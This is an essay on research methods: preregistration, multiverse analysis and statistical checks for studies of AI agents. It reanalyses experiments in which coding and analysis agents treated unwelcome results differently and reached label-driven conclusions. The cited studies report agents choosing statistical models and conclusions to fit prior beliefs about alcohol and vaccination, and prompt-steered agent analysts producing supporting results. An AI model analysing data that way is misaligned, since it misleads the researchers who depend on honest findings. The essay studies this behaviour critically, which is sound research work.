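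To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number presented earlier. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by choosing different specifications.

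The range overstates how much the analysis alone can change a result, because only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis. The other factors define 1,215 different experiments, and some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and draws no conclusion about anchoring. The demonstration is good evidence that researchers shouldn't choose the model, prompt and tasks after seeing results, but weaker evidence of how much a result can vary across the 72 ways of analysing one set of transcripts.

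Vaccaro notes that in research on people, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is some evidence that preregistration reduces selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also tend to study different questions.

### When a rerun costs a dollar

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models in place of people in economic experiments. They doubt that preregistering such experiments is worth the trouble. Vaccaro quotes them as saying that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The experiments in an earlier version of the paper (Horton, 2023) cost about $50 in total.

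A good argument for this is that a sceptic who can repeat an entire experiment in an afternoon, with other prompts and measures, doesn't need to trust a registry. Fresh data also remove the bias from searching the old data for a favourable result. If a researcher picks the most favourable of 72 analyses on one set of transcripts and then applies only that analysis to an independent set, the second test has the usual 5% false-positive rate.

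Vaccaro replies that when analyses take less work, searching through them becomes easier too, so researchers need to set a limit that the work itself used to impose. She also doubts that sceptics will check. Published code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show what the researcher tried and abandoned, and reviewers rarely have time to explore the alternatives.

The argument from cheap reruns is much weaker for paired studies of checking than for the experiments Horton and colleagues had in mind, because a sceptic who reruns the same pairs repeats any error that came from the choice of pairs. If the average effect across all possible pairs were zero and the other planning values held, a false finding would recur in the same direction in about 15% of reruns with the same pairs, compared with 2.5% of studies with new pairs. Reruns are fairly cheap, since 43 pairs with five runs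 of each version would cost between about $120 and $530 at the $0.27 to $1.24 per task that Sun and colleagues report for one model. But building 43 new pairs would take 86 working days, at two days per pair.

### Secret pilots and arbitrary plans

A researcher can try many analyses in private and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's preregistration template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A researcher can still lie, but the answers are in a dated document that others can compare with the raw logs.

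In a paired study, running the main study on new pairs protects against bias from the choice of measure better than disclosing the pilot does. A researcher can explore a pilot freely if none of its pairs enter the main study, because the main data then can't influence the choice of measure. If the main study reuses the pilot's pairs, disclosing the pilot doesn't remove the bias.

A researcher could also register several plans and reveal only the successful one. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework does so by making plans public after an embargo. A plan is also useless if nobody reads it. Collins, in *the preregistration halo*, describes researchers who claimed to have preregistered all their confirmatory analyses, although their plan didn't mention the comparison behind their paper's main claim. The reviewers seem not to have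 compared the paper with the plan.

A more fundamental objection is that any single plan is arbitrary. If 72 analyses are defensible, registering one in advance doesn't make it better than the other 71. One honest researcher might register a count of test-framework calls and find nothing, while another registers a count of reopened files and finds a large effect. Both have controlled their error rates, but readers of either study would learn little about how agents check their work. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and suggests that researchers can register a set of analyses and a rule for combining the results.

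### Reporting every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination, and reports all the results. For the drug-trial study, this would mean plotting all 72 estimates in order of size and marking which options produced each one. Readers could then see, for example, that the effect appears under every counting rule but disappears if the window covers the whole transcript.

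The number of significant results isn't a significance test, because the analyses share data. The analyst can test them together by extending the sign-flip test. This means randomly swapping the two labels within whole pairs, recalculating every analysis each time, and recording how often the median estimate is at least as far from no effect as the observed median. It makes sense to test the 36 differences and the 36 ratios separately, since they are in different units and can legitimately disagree.

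The share of analyses that show an effect depends on which options the researcher includes. Suppose only one of the four definitions of a check detects the effect, so that at most 18 of the 72 analyses show it. If the researcher adds four more definitions that resemble the three unsuccessful ones, the maximum share falls from 25% to 12.5%, although nothing about the agent has changed. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection that most multiverse analyses don't justify treating the included alternatives as equally good. Publication alone isn't a reason to give a poor counting rule the same weight as a good one.

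A list of analytic choices made beforehand can also omit some. The ForkSCOPE system instead extracts choices from the code of completed analyses. Balaji and colleagues report that in one earlier project, about a third of 1,120 extracted choices didn't fit the categories the researchers had set up.

A multiverse analysis is therefore useful for showing how fragile a result is, but a registered primary measure is a better way to decide whether the hypothesis passed. Running the other 71 analyses on the same transcripts takes little work beyond the coding, so the best plan seems to be to register one analysis as the test and the full list as a check on its robustness. If the primary result is significant but most reasonable alternatives point the other way, readers should hesitate to generalise from it. If the primary result is not significant, a few favourable alternatives should not change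 that verdict.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration assumes that the data don't exist when the researcher commits to the plan. This is hard to guarantee with a released model, which anyone can query privately beforehand. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that the researcher develop the procedure on current models, register it with precise criteria for eligible future models, and run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

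They tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Since the reviews predate widely available language models, the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero, and a "hack" succeeded if a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs, so a hack succeeded if a model chose it in at least 53% of them.

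The experiment covered 20 models from four providers and 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches. When a configuration hacked one model, Thomas and colleagues checked whether it also hacked the next model released. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 53.5% to 87.5% for the reviews and 58.2% to 83.7% for the diaries.

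They also followed their own protocol, registering the plan in March 2026. Grok 4.20 was the first eligible model to appear. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the model before it, and six of these failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, but starting from GPT 5.3, the latest model on the list, gives a similar result, with five failures out of five.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because a configuration can also miss the threshold for ordinary reasons. In the diary task, 24% of all valid results (44 of 184) reached the 53% threshold, and the next model after a successful hack reached it only 27% of the time. Coin flips would reach it about 31% of the time. Most of the diary hacks therefore look like luck, and new data of any kind would probably have exposed them. For the reviews, about 12% of all results reached the threshold, compared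 with 26% after a successful hack. Some of the review configurations seem to have biased several models in the same way, and a new model offers less protection against that.

The protocol appeared to reduce statistical power very little. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create real effects, a measurement with the next model confirmed them about as often as a second measurement with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

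This evidence comes from models labelling short texts whose true labels are known, not from models carrying out long tasks with tools. It shows that results obtained with a favourable prompt often fail to carry over to another model. It does not show how often results obtained with a favourable definition of a check would fail to carry over, because the experiment did not vary the outcome measure. There is also no known true value for how much more an agent checks unwelcome results, so if the next model shows no difference, the original finding may have been false or the new model may behave differently.

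Waiting for a new model is therefore suitable for a claim about agents in general. New pairs are a better source of unseen data for a claim about one particular agent, because testing a different agent doesn't settle that claim.

### When agents do the analysis

Researchers may also have agents code the transcripts and analyse the counts, and the instructions they give those agents are then another choice. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, studied how much such instructions matter. Agents using four language models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. One dataset came from a project in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Of those teams, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

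Every agent had to estimate the same specified quantity but could choose how to clean the data and which model to fit. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed an audit by another language model. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one. The audit rejected 57% of the analyses from the most encouraging prompt and 21% from the most sceptical, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

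Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a stronger effect when agents were given opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Although all the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, they tended to reach opposing conclusions, and 86% of their reports passed review by another AI system.

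That study's design may explain part of the contrast. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents explored and grew again when they picked a final analysis. Human analysts who make choices after seeing the data, a problem known as forking paths, would produce the same pattern. It therefore seems risky to let an agent analyse verification counts with the version labels visible and no fixed plan.

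Miao and colleagues also use agents to judge how unusual a reported result is. They collect many analyses that pass review and calculate an "m-value" for the reported estimate $t_0$:

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\},$$

where *T* is the estimate from an analysis drawn at random from the collection. If a researcher reported the third-highest of the 72 estimates in the drug-trial study, *m* would be 2 × 3/72 ≈ 0.08. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the researcher chose that analysis, but not evidence that it is wrong. The best counting rule may give an unusual answer because most of the alternatives are poor.

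### A preregistration for the drug-trial study

The following plan is for a study of whether one agent checks unwelcome results more than welcome ones in data-analysis tasks like the drug trial. Its numbers are invented or come from the planning values.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Across tasks of this kind, the average within-pair difference in checks is not zero. The researcher expects it to be positive. |
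| Model version | One exact model identifier, with the access dates, reasoning effort, tool software and full prompts attached. The temperature is 1. Runs of the two versions alternate in random order. |
| Counting rule | Every tool call that reruns the analysis, runs a test or reopens a file adds one check. A call that does several of these adds one. |
| Window | From the first tool output that shows which way the result points until the agent submits its answer. |
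| Blinded coding | A script hides the version, the direction of all results and the agent's comments. Two people code every transcript independently and settle disagreements before seeing the labels. |
| Primary measure | The verification count. |
| Scale | The difference in mean checks per run, averaged over pairs. The test is a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level, with the pair as the unit of analysis. |
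| *K* and *P* | Five runs of each version in at least 43 pairs, or 430 runs. This gives 80% power for a difference of 2 checks. |
| Exclusions | No run is excluded for having too many or too few checks. The researcher drops a pair only if the data file proves faulty, and decides this without seeing the counts. |
| Failed runs | A new run replaces one that ends in a server fault or never reaches the window. Runs with a wrong answer or no answer stay in. |
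| Cut-off runs | The limit is 300 model calls. A run that reaches it keeps its count at that point. A model for censored counts is a secondary analysis. |
| Stopping rule | After 20 complete pairs, a script reports the variance of the differences but not their average. The researcher uses it to set the final number of pairs, between 43 and 80. There is no early significance test. |
| Pilot history | Ten other pairs with three runs of each version, two prompts and three counting rules. The average difference was 1.4 checks, with a standard error of 1.7. No pilot pair enters the main study. |
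| Robustness | All 72 analyses, reported in full whatever they show. |
| Exploratory analyses | Token totals, separate counts of reruns, tests and reopened files, the scrutiny index, and differences between subjects. The report labels these as exploratory and draws no confirmatory conclusions from them. |

Coders can sometimes work out the direction of the results even when it is hidden, for example from a command that checks whether the treatment labels are reversed. The researcher can ask them to guess which version of the results each transcript involved and report how often they are right. If a language model does the coding instead, the plan should fix the model's version and prompt, and people should code a sample for comparison.

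Replacing failed runs could also introduce bias. A longer run has more chances to hit a server fault, so if unwelcome results lead to longer runs, replacement will remove more long runs from the version with unwelcome results. The researcher should report the number of failures in each version and repeat the analysis with the partial counts from failed runs included.

The plan also needs to state how to interpret a non-significant result. With 43 pairs and the planning values, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 checks on either side of the estimate. An interval from −0.9 to 1.9 would rule out an average effect of 2 checks, but one from −0.2 to 2.6 would not.

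Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends documenting every departure from the plan. If the provider withdraws the model after 30 pairs, for example, the researcher should analyse those 30 and report the loss of power. Finishing the study with a newer model would mix two agents in one average, so any runs with the replacement belong in a separate analysis.

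## Two published experiments examined by these standards

Two experiments from 2026 report counts that can be examined by these standards. Yang's experiment, mentioned at the start, tested whether agents work differently when a result conflicts with their prior beliefs. The other compared agents on tidy and untidy code. It also used paired, repeated runs and reports much more about how its counts vary, though it did not study biased checking.

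### Alcohol, vaccination and the same numbers

Yang gave four agents simulated medical records for 20,000 people and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or "Exposure X" and kept the numbers identical. Yang also measured, rather than assumed, which results the agents would find unwelcome. In 162 forced choices between claims, every agent rated alcohol the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination the least likely.

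The answer depends on which variables the agent's statistical model adjusts for. Adjusting for people's health before the exposure gives the right answer, but adjusting for doctor visits and medicines recorded afterwards gives a wrong one, because the exposure may have affected them. In the harmful-effect design, the exposure causes cancer, and adjusting for the later variables hides part of the harm. In the null-effect design, the exposure has no effect, and adjusting for the later variables makes it look harmful.

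Each design had ten datasets, and each agent analysed every dataset five times under each label. In the terms used here, that makes ten pairs with five runs of each version. Yang counted the shell commands that a run issued after it first fitted the correct model:

| Agent | Harmful effect, alcohol | Harmful effect, vaccination | Null effect, alcohol | Null effect, vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
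| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 | 19.24 | 17.56 | 14.24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 | 4.18 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.18 | 4.80 | 5.14 |

Having two designs is the best feature of the experiment. With only the harmful-effect design, we couldn't tell whether agents work more when a result is unwelcome or whether the word "vaccination" always leads to more commands. Let *L* be the number of extra commands that the vaccination label causes whatever the result, and *s* the number that an unwelcome result causes. Harm is unwelcome for vaccination, while the absence of harm is unwelcome for alcohol, so the gap between vaccination and alcohol is

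$$\text{gap}_{\text{harmful}} = L + s, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{null}} = L - s.$$

Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels *L* and leaves 2*s*. The last two columns below show how many standard errors this difference is from zero, assuming 50 independent runs per cell.

| Agent | Gap, harmful effect | Gap, null effect | Difference (2*s*) | Standard errors, Poisson | Standard errors, α = 0.25 |
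|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.40 | −0.13 | 3.53 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +3.28 | −3.32 | 6.60 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | +2.26 | −0.45 | 2.71 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.20 | +0.34 | −0.14 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Three agents issued more commands after an unwelcome result, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows no sign of doing so.

### How much the averages can support

Yang's table gives no standard errors or intervals for the command counts, so readers have to assume how much runs vary, and the Gemini results depend heavily on that assumption. Gemini's null-effect gap of 3.32 commands is 4.2 standard errors from zero if the counts are Poisson, but only 1.9 if α is 0.25. Its harmful-effect gap falls from 3.9 standard errors to 1.7. At an α of 0.25, neither gap is significant alone, but the two combined are. If α is above about 0.44, the combined result isn't significant either.

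The assumption hardly matters for Opus. Its harmful-effect gap would remain significant unless α exceeded about 6.8, where the standard deviation of the underlying command rate between runs would be 2.6 times the mean rate. Its null-effect gap of 0.13 is about half a standard error from zero under either assumption.

Yang reports that the pattern "reverses for three of the four agents". The signs reverse, but with α at 0.25 the reversed gaps for Opus and GLM are less than one standard error from zero. In the null-effect design, the 95% interval for Opus's extra commands under the alcohol label runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, which excludes anything close to the 3.4 extra commands in the other design. Opus is better described as working much more when vaccination appeared harmful, and about as much as usual when alcohol appeared harmless.

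This also complicates the equations above, which assume that both kinds of unwelcome result have the same effect. For Opus, solving them gives *s* ≈ 1.8 and *L* ≈ 1.6. But *L* could be zero if unexpected harm prompts 3.4 extra commands and unexpected harmlessness prompts almost none. The two gaps are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The counts for "Exposure X", which Yang's table omits, would help show whether the vaccination label raises the count or the alcohol label lowers it.

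The choice of scale matters here too. In the harmful-effect design, Opus and Gemini have nearly equal differences, 3.40 and 3.28 commands, but their ratios are about 4.1 and 1.2. With both designs combined, Gemini has the largest response to unwelcome results in commands per run, at 3.3 against 1.8 for Opus and 1.4 for GLM. But it has the smallest by the geometric mean of each agent's two ratios, at 1.2 against 2.1 for Opus and 1.6 for GLM. The data can therefore support a claim that an agent responds to unwelcome results, but a ranking of the agents depends on the scale.

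All these calculations treat the runs in a cell as independent, which makes the standard errors too small if the gap varies between datasets. That variation may well be small, since one program generated all the datasets, but nobody can check this without the counts for each dataset.

### Counting only the runs that reach a certain step

Yang's averages include only runs in which the agent fitted the correct model at some point. This is a natural choice, since an agent can't react to a correct result it never saw. But if the label affects which runs reach that step, the two averages cover different kinds of run.

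Suppose half of all runs follow a quick strategy with 4 later commands and half a thorough one with 12, whatever the label. In the welcome version, every run fits the correct model, so the average is 8. In the unwelcome version, half of the quick runs settle on another model and never fit the correct one. The average among the remaining runs is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 4}{0.75} \approx 9.3.$$

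The agent appears to check the unwelcome result more, even though no run issued an extra command. If the thorough runs had dropped out instead, the average would have fallen to 6.7.

The published figures imply that Yang left out runs from at least three of the 16 cells, all under the alcohol label. The average of 50 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.02, so the averages of 1.65 and 3.67 must come from fewer than 50 runs. Yang also reports that 73% of Opus's alcohol runs in the harmful-effect design went on to adjust for the later variables, and 73% of 50 is not a whole number. One missing run in each of these three cells would produce the published numbers, and the other 13 cells are consistent with all 50 runs.

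The bias is therefore probably small. If Opus's missing run in the null-effect design had issued 20 commands, the gap would have been 0.50 instead of 0.13. Researchers who lose more runs should report how many runs reached the step in each version and start the count from something every run does, such as producing its first estimate of any kind.

### Suspicion of a surprising result

Reversing the true effect rules out a fixed difference in checking between the labels, but the agent may still be responding reasonably to a surprising result. Vaccines rarely cause cancer, so an analysis showing that they do is more likely to contain a mistake than one showing the same for alcohol, and a careful human analyst would also check it more thoroughly.

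Not every command is a check. Yang instructed agents in the prompt not to use the shell to print or validate their final answer, which keeps some irrelevant commands out of the count. The remaining commands could draw plots, fit new models or run tests, and a single command can fit several models. A researcher with the transcripts could apply a counting rule like the one for the drug trial to see whether the extra commands were checks or attempts to get a different answer.

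The agents' final choices of statistical model are stronger evidence of bias. The data dictionary described the doctor visits and medicines as follow-up measurements under every label, so the reason to leave them out was always the same. Yet in the harmful-effect design, Opus preferred a model that included them in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs, and GLM did so in 72% and 40%. In the null-effect design, where including these variables creates apparent harm, GLM preferred such a model in 20% of alcohol runs and Gemini in 12%, but neither did in any vaccination run. Opus never did under either label, so its choices, like its command counts, show a bias only in the harmful-effect design.

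The labels clearly affected the conclusions. In the harmful-effect design, the share of runs that concluded the exposure causes cancer was higher for alcohol than for vaccination by 84 percentage points for Opus, 70 for Gemini and 88 for GLM. These gaps are far larger than run-to-run variation could produce with 50 runs per cell.

The first step towards settling the rest is to publish the command count for each run with its dataset, label and design. An analyst could then use a t-test to compare the ten within-pair differences in one design with the ten in the other, relying on the observed spread instead of the guess about α.

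New data could show whether the agent did extra work because the result was surprising or because it was searching for a preferred answer. Yang ran two extra versions of the prompt with GLM. One specified exactly which effect to estimate, and the other also labelled the later variables as post-exposure. In the vaccination runs, the share concluding that there was harm rose from 12% to 28% and then 46%. Counting commands in these runs would show whether the extra work continues when there is less room to choose a statistical model. If it does, the extra work looks more like checking a surprising result.

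Supporting a claim about unwelcome results in general also requires more topics. All twenty datasets compare alcohol with vaccination, so they can't be used to estimate how the effect varies by topic. Yang found that labels also changed agents' conclusions about election fraud and military conflict, but only the medical experiment reversed the true effect. Repeating both designs with a few dozen other exposures would be more useful than adding runs to this one.

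### The same task in clean and messy code

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether messy code makes an agent's work more expensive. Both work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding problems in code. They built six pairs of code repositories. The two repositories in each pair behave identically but differ in how many problems SonarSource's software finds. Agents produced three of the pairs by degrading clean code and three by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version of the repository, for 660 runs.

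The pairs are carefully made. Three repositories are private, so the model can't have seen them in training. Task descriptions name no files or functions, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself. Hidden tests check only the program's external behaviour. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a reference solution passes these tests on both sides of the pair and that the unchanged code fails them.

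The agent succeeded about equally often on both sides, with average pass rates of 0.913 on cleaner code and 0.921 on messier code. The main differences were in how it worked:

| Measure | Change on cleaner code |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | −7.1% |
| Output tokens | −8.5% |
| Reasoning text | −11.1% |
| Conversation turns | −7.0% |
| Turns before first edit | −3.6% |
| Characters before first edit | −4.6% |
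| Files read | +3.2% |
| Repeat visits to edited files | −33.8% |
| Lines edited | −3.2% |

A repeat visit means that the agent reopens a file it has already read and edited, which the rule in the invented drug trial would count as a check. The 33.8% fall on cleaner code means that the agent made about 1.5 times as many repeat visits on messier code, close to the ratio of 1.57 in the drug trial. If a researcher's unwelcome versions happened to contain messier code, the messiness alone could produce a difference of that size.

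However, the two sides of each pair differ in more than tidiness. In one pair, the cleaner side had about 8,200 more lines of comments. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments and reran that pair's tasks with five runs per side. Before the change, the agent used 1.2% more input tokens on the cleaner code than on the other side; afterward, it used 18.0% fewer. Some of that shift comes from the agent reading shorter files, and some is probably noise. They conclude that comments did not cause the savings, but decline to claim that the main results understate those savings.

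### 660 runs, 33 tasks, six repositories

Across the ten runs of a task on the same version of the code, the highest input-token total was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. If the totals are roughly log-normal, that ratio implies a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean, close to the one-third implied by the figures from Bai and colleagues. On one task, the ten runs on cleaner code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million tokens, and those on messier code used between 1.8 and 14.3 million.

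With ten runs on each side, run-to-run noise gives the percentage difference on a single task a standard error of about

$$30\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}} \approx 13\%.$$

Excluding six control tasks, the differences ranged from 47% fewer tokens on cleaner code to 44% more. A normal sample of 27 has a range of about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation between tasks was roughly 23 percentage points. Noise alone would give a standard deviation of 13 points, and subtracting its variance from the total leaves a true standard deviation of about 19 points. Cleaner code seems to reduce token use on some tasks and increase it on others.

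Trivedi and Schmitt acknowledge that the difference on any one task may be noise, but argue that the overall figures hold because they pool hundreds of runs. That is a good argument about these particular tasks. Run-to-run noise alone would give the average difference a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a saving of 7% is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. For a claim about coding tasks in general, which also has to allow for variation between tasks, the standard error is about 4.4 points and the saving is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. (Both figures treat the tasks as equally large.)

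Counting tasks leads to a similar conclusion. The agent used fewer input tokens on cleaner code in 16 tasks and more in 11, and fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 44% of the time. The median reduction was 4.5%. The 7.1% figure is larger because it comes from a ratio of sums, which gives more weight to tasks that use more tokens. In the SonarSource article *Your AI bill is a code quality problem*, Carlsen-Phelan reports the 16-to-11 split but still advises teams that the evidence is enough to act on.

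Tasks in the same repository also share whatever its cleaning or degrading did to the code, so there may be only six independent observations. The comparison of comment volumes covers four of the six pairs. Before the comments were evened out, agents used 1.2% to 5.2% more input tokens on the cleaner side in three of these pairs and 29.0% fewer in the fourth. The messier side of that fourth pair had more than six times as much complexity per line as the cleaner side, compared with less than twice as much in every other pair. An analyst with the data should check whether any saving remains without that pair.

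This also makes the company's first announcement look too strong. *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, by Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi, states that the cleaner side of "every pair" was less expensive in the first 540 runs. It does disclose that the study was not done by a third party.

Repeat visits are the best-supported difference, because they fell in all six repositories, by 7% to 69%. A sign-flip test with the repository as the unit gives p = 2/64 ≈ 0.031. That is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give with six repositories, so no result could remain significant after a correction for ten measures. The number of files read rose slightly, so an index averaging the two measures would have hidden part of the change.

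### A filter that removes ordinary runs

Before averaging, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped every run that was more than 50% above or below the median of the ten runs for the same task and side, which removed 9.7% of the runs. They don't say which measure the filter used, but input tokens would fit well. If token totals are log-normal with a standard deviation of 30%, about 8.7% of ordinary runs lie more than 50% above the median and about 1% lie more than 50% below it, for a total of about 9.7%.

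So the filter seems to have removed the normal long tail of token use rather than broken runs. That makes the published saving too small if very long searches by the agent are more common on messier code, and too large if they are more common on cleaner code. The unfiltered averages are needed to tell which happened.

Psychologists disagree about filters of this kind. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, shows that removing outliers separately within each condition produces far too many false findings, and recommends applying one rule to all the data together. Karch, in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, replies that when the groups really differ, even a rule that ignores the conditions biases the estimate and almost always invalidates the confidence interval. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on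 the Expected Contamination* defends filtering each condition separately when a common filter would worsen selection bias.

The drug trial shows how much the choice can matter. Its welcome runs had 6, 11 and 4 checks, and its unwelcome runs had 9, 7 and 17. Filtering each version around its own median removes the 11 and the 17, and the difference between the mean counts falls from 4 checks to 3. Filtering all six runs around their common median of 8 removes only the 17, and the difference falls to 1. A common filter removes more runs from the version with higher counts, as did the earlier rule against runs with more than 20 checks.

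André's warning applies mainly to tests that use the spread of the runs left after filtering, because filtering makes that spread too small. A sign-flip test on whole pairs avoids this problem, because swapping a pair's labels still only reverses the sign of its filtered difference. The test doesn't avoid the bias that Karch describes, so the unfiltered average is still the better main estimate.

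Filters like this are especially unsuitable for small counts. If the median number of repeat visits is 1, runs with 0 or 2 visits differ from it by 100%, so a filter applied to that measure would drop them.

### Control tasks

Six of the 33 tasks were controls, in parts of the code where the two sides are identical, so any difference there must come from noise or a fault in the procedure. On the cleaner side, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens and edited 12% more lines. The pass rates were equal.

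Repeat visits fell by 75% on the control tasks, a larger percentage than in the main results. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute this to three re-reads on a single task. This would be consistent with four re-reads on the messier side and one on the cleaner side. If each of five re-reads were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. A percentage without the counts behind it can be very misleading when an action is rare.

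The controls are a good idea, but six tasks with ten runs per side provide little reassurance. If their run-to-run noise is the same as in the other tasks, the standard error for input tokens is about 5.4 percentage points, so the controls could easily miss a procedural fault that changes token use by several per cent. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 45 control tasks, or about 75 runs per side of these six. More runs would be enough because a control task has no true effect that could vary between tasks.

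A study of biased checking could use controls too. In the drug trial, the researcher could rename the drug and the placebo "treatment A" and "treatment B" and remove the sponsor's expectation. Swapping the labels would then reverse the result without making it more or less welcome. If the agent still checked one version more, the cause would be something other than how welcome the result was.

To settle the general claim about clean code, Trivedi and Schmitt could first publish the average of each measure for every task and side, with and without the filter. An analyst could then test the differences by task and by repository, and compare the ratio of sums with the geometric mean ratio. If the rough variances above are right, a new study with ten runs per side would need about 85 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 7% saving. With five runs per side, it would need about 114 tasks but fewer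 runs in total (1,140 instead of 1,700). The tasks should come from many more than six repositories. Repeat visits would be a sensible primary measure.
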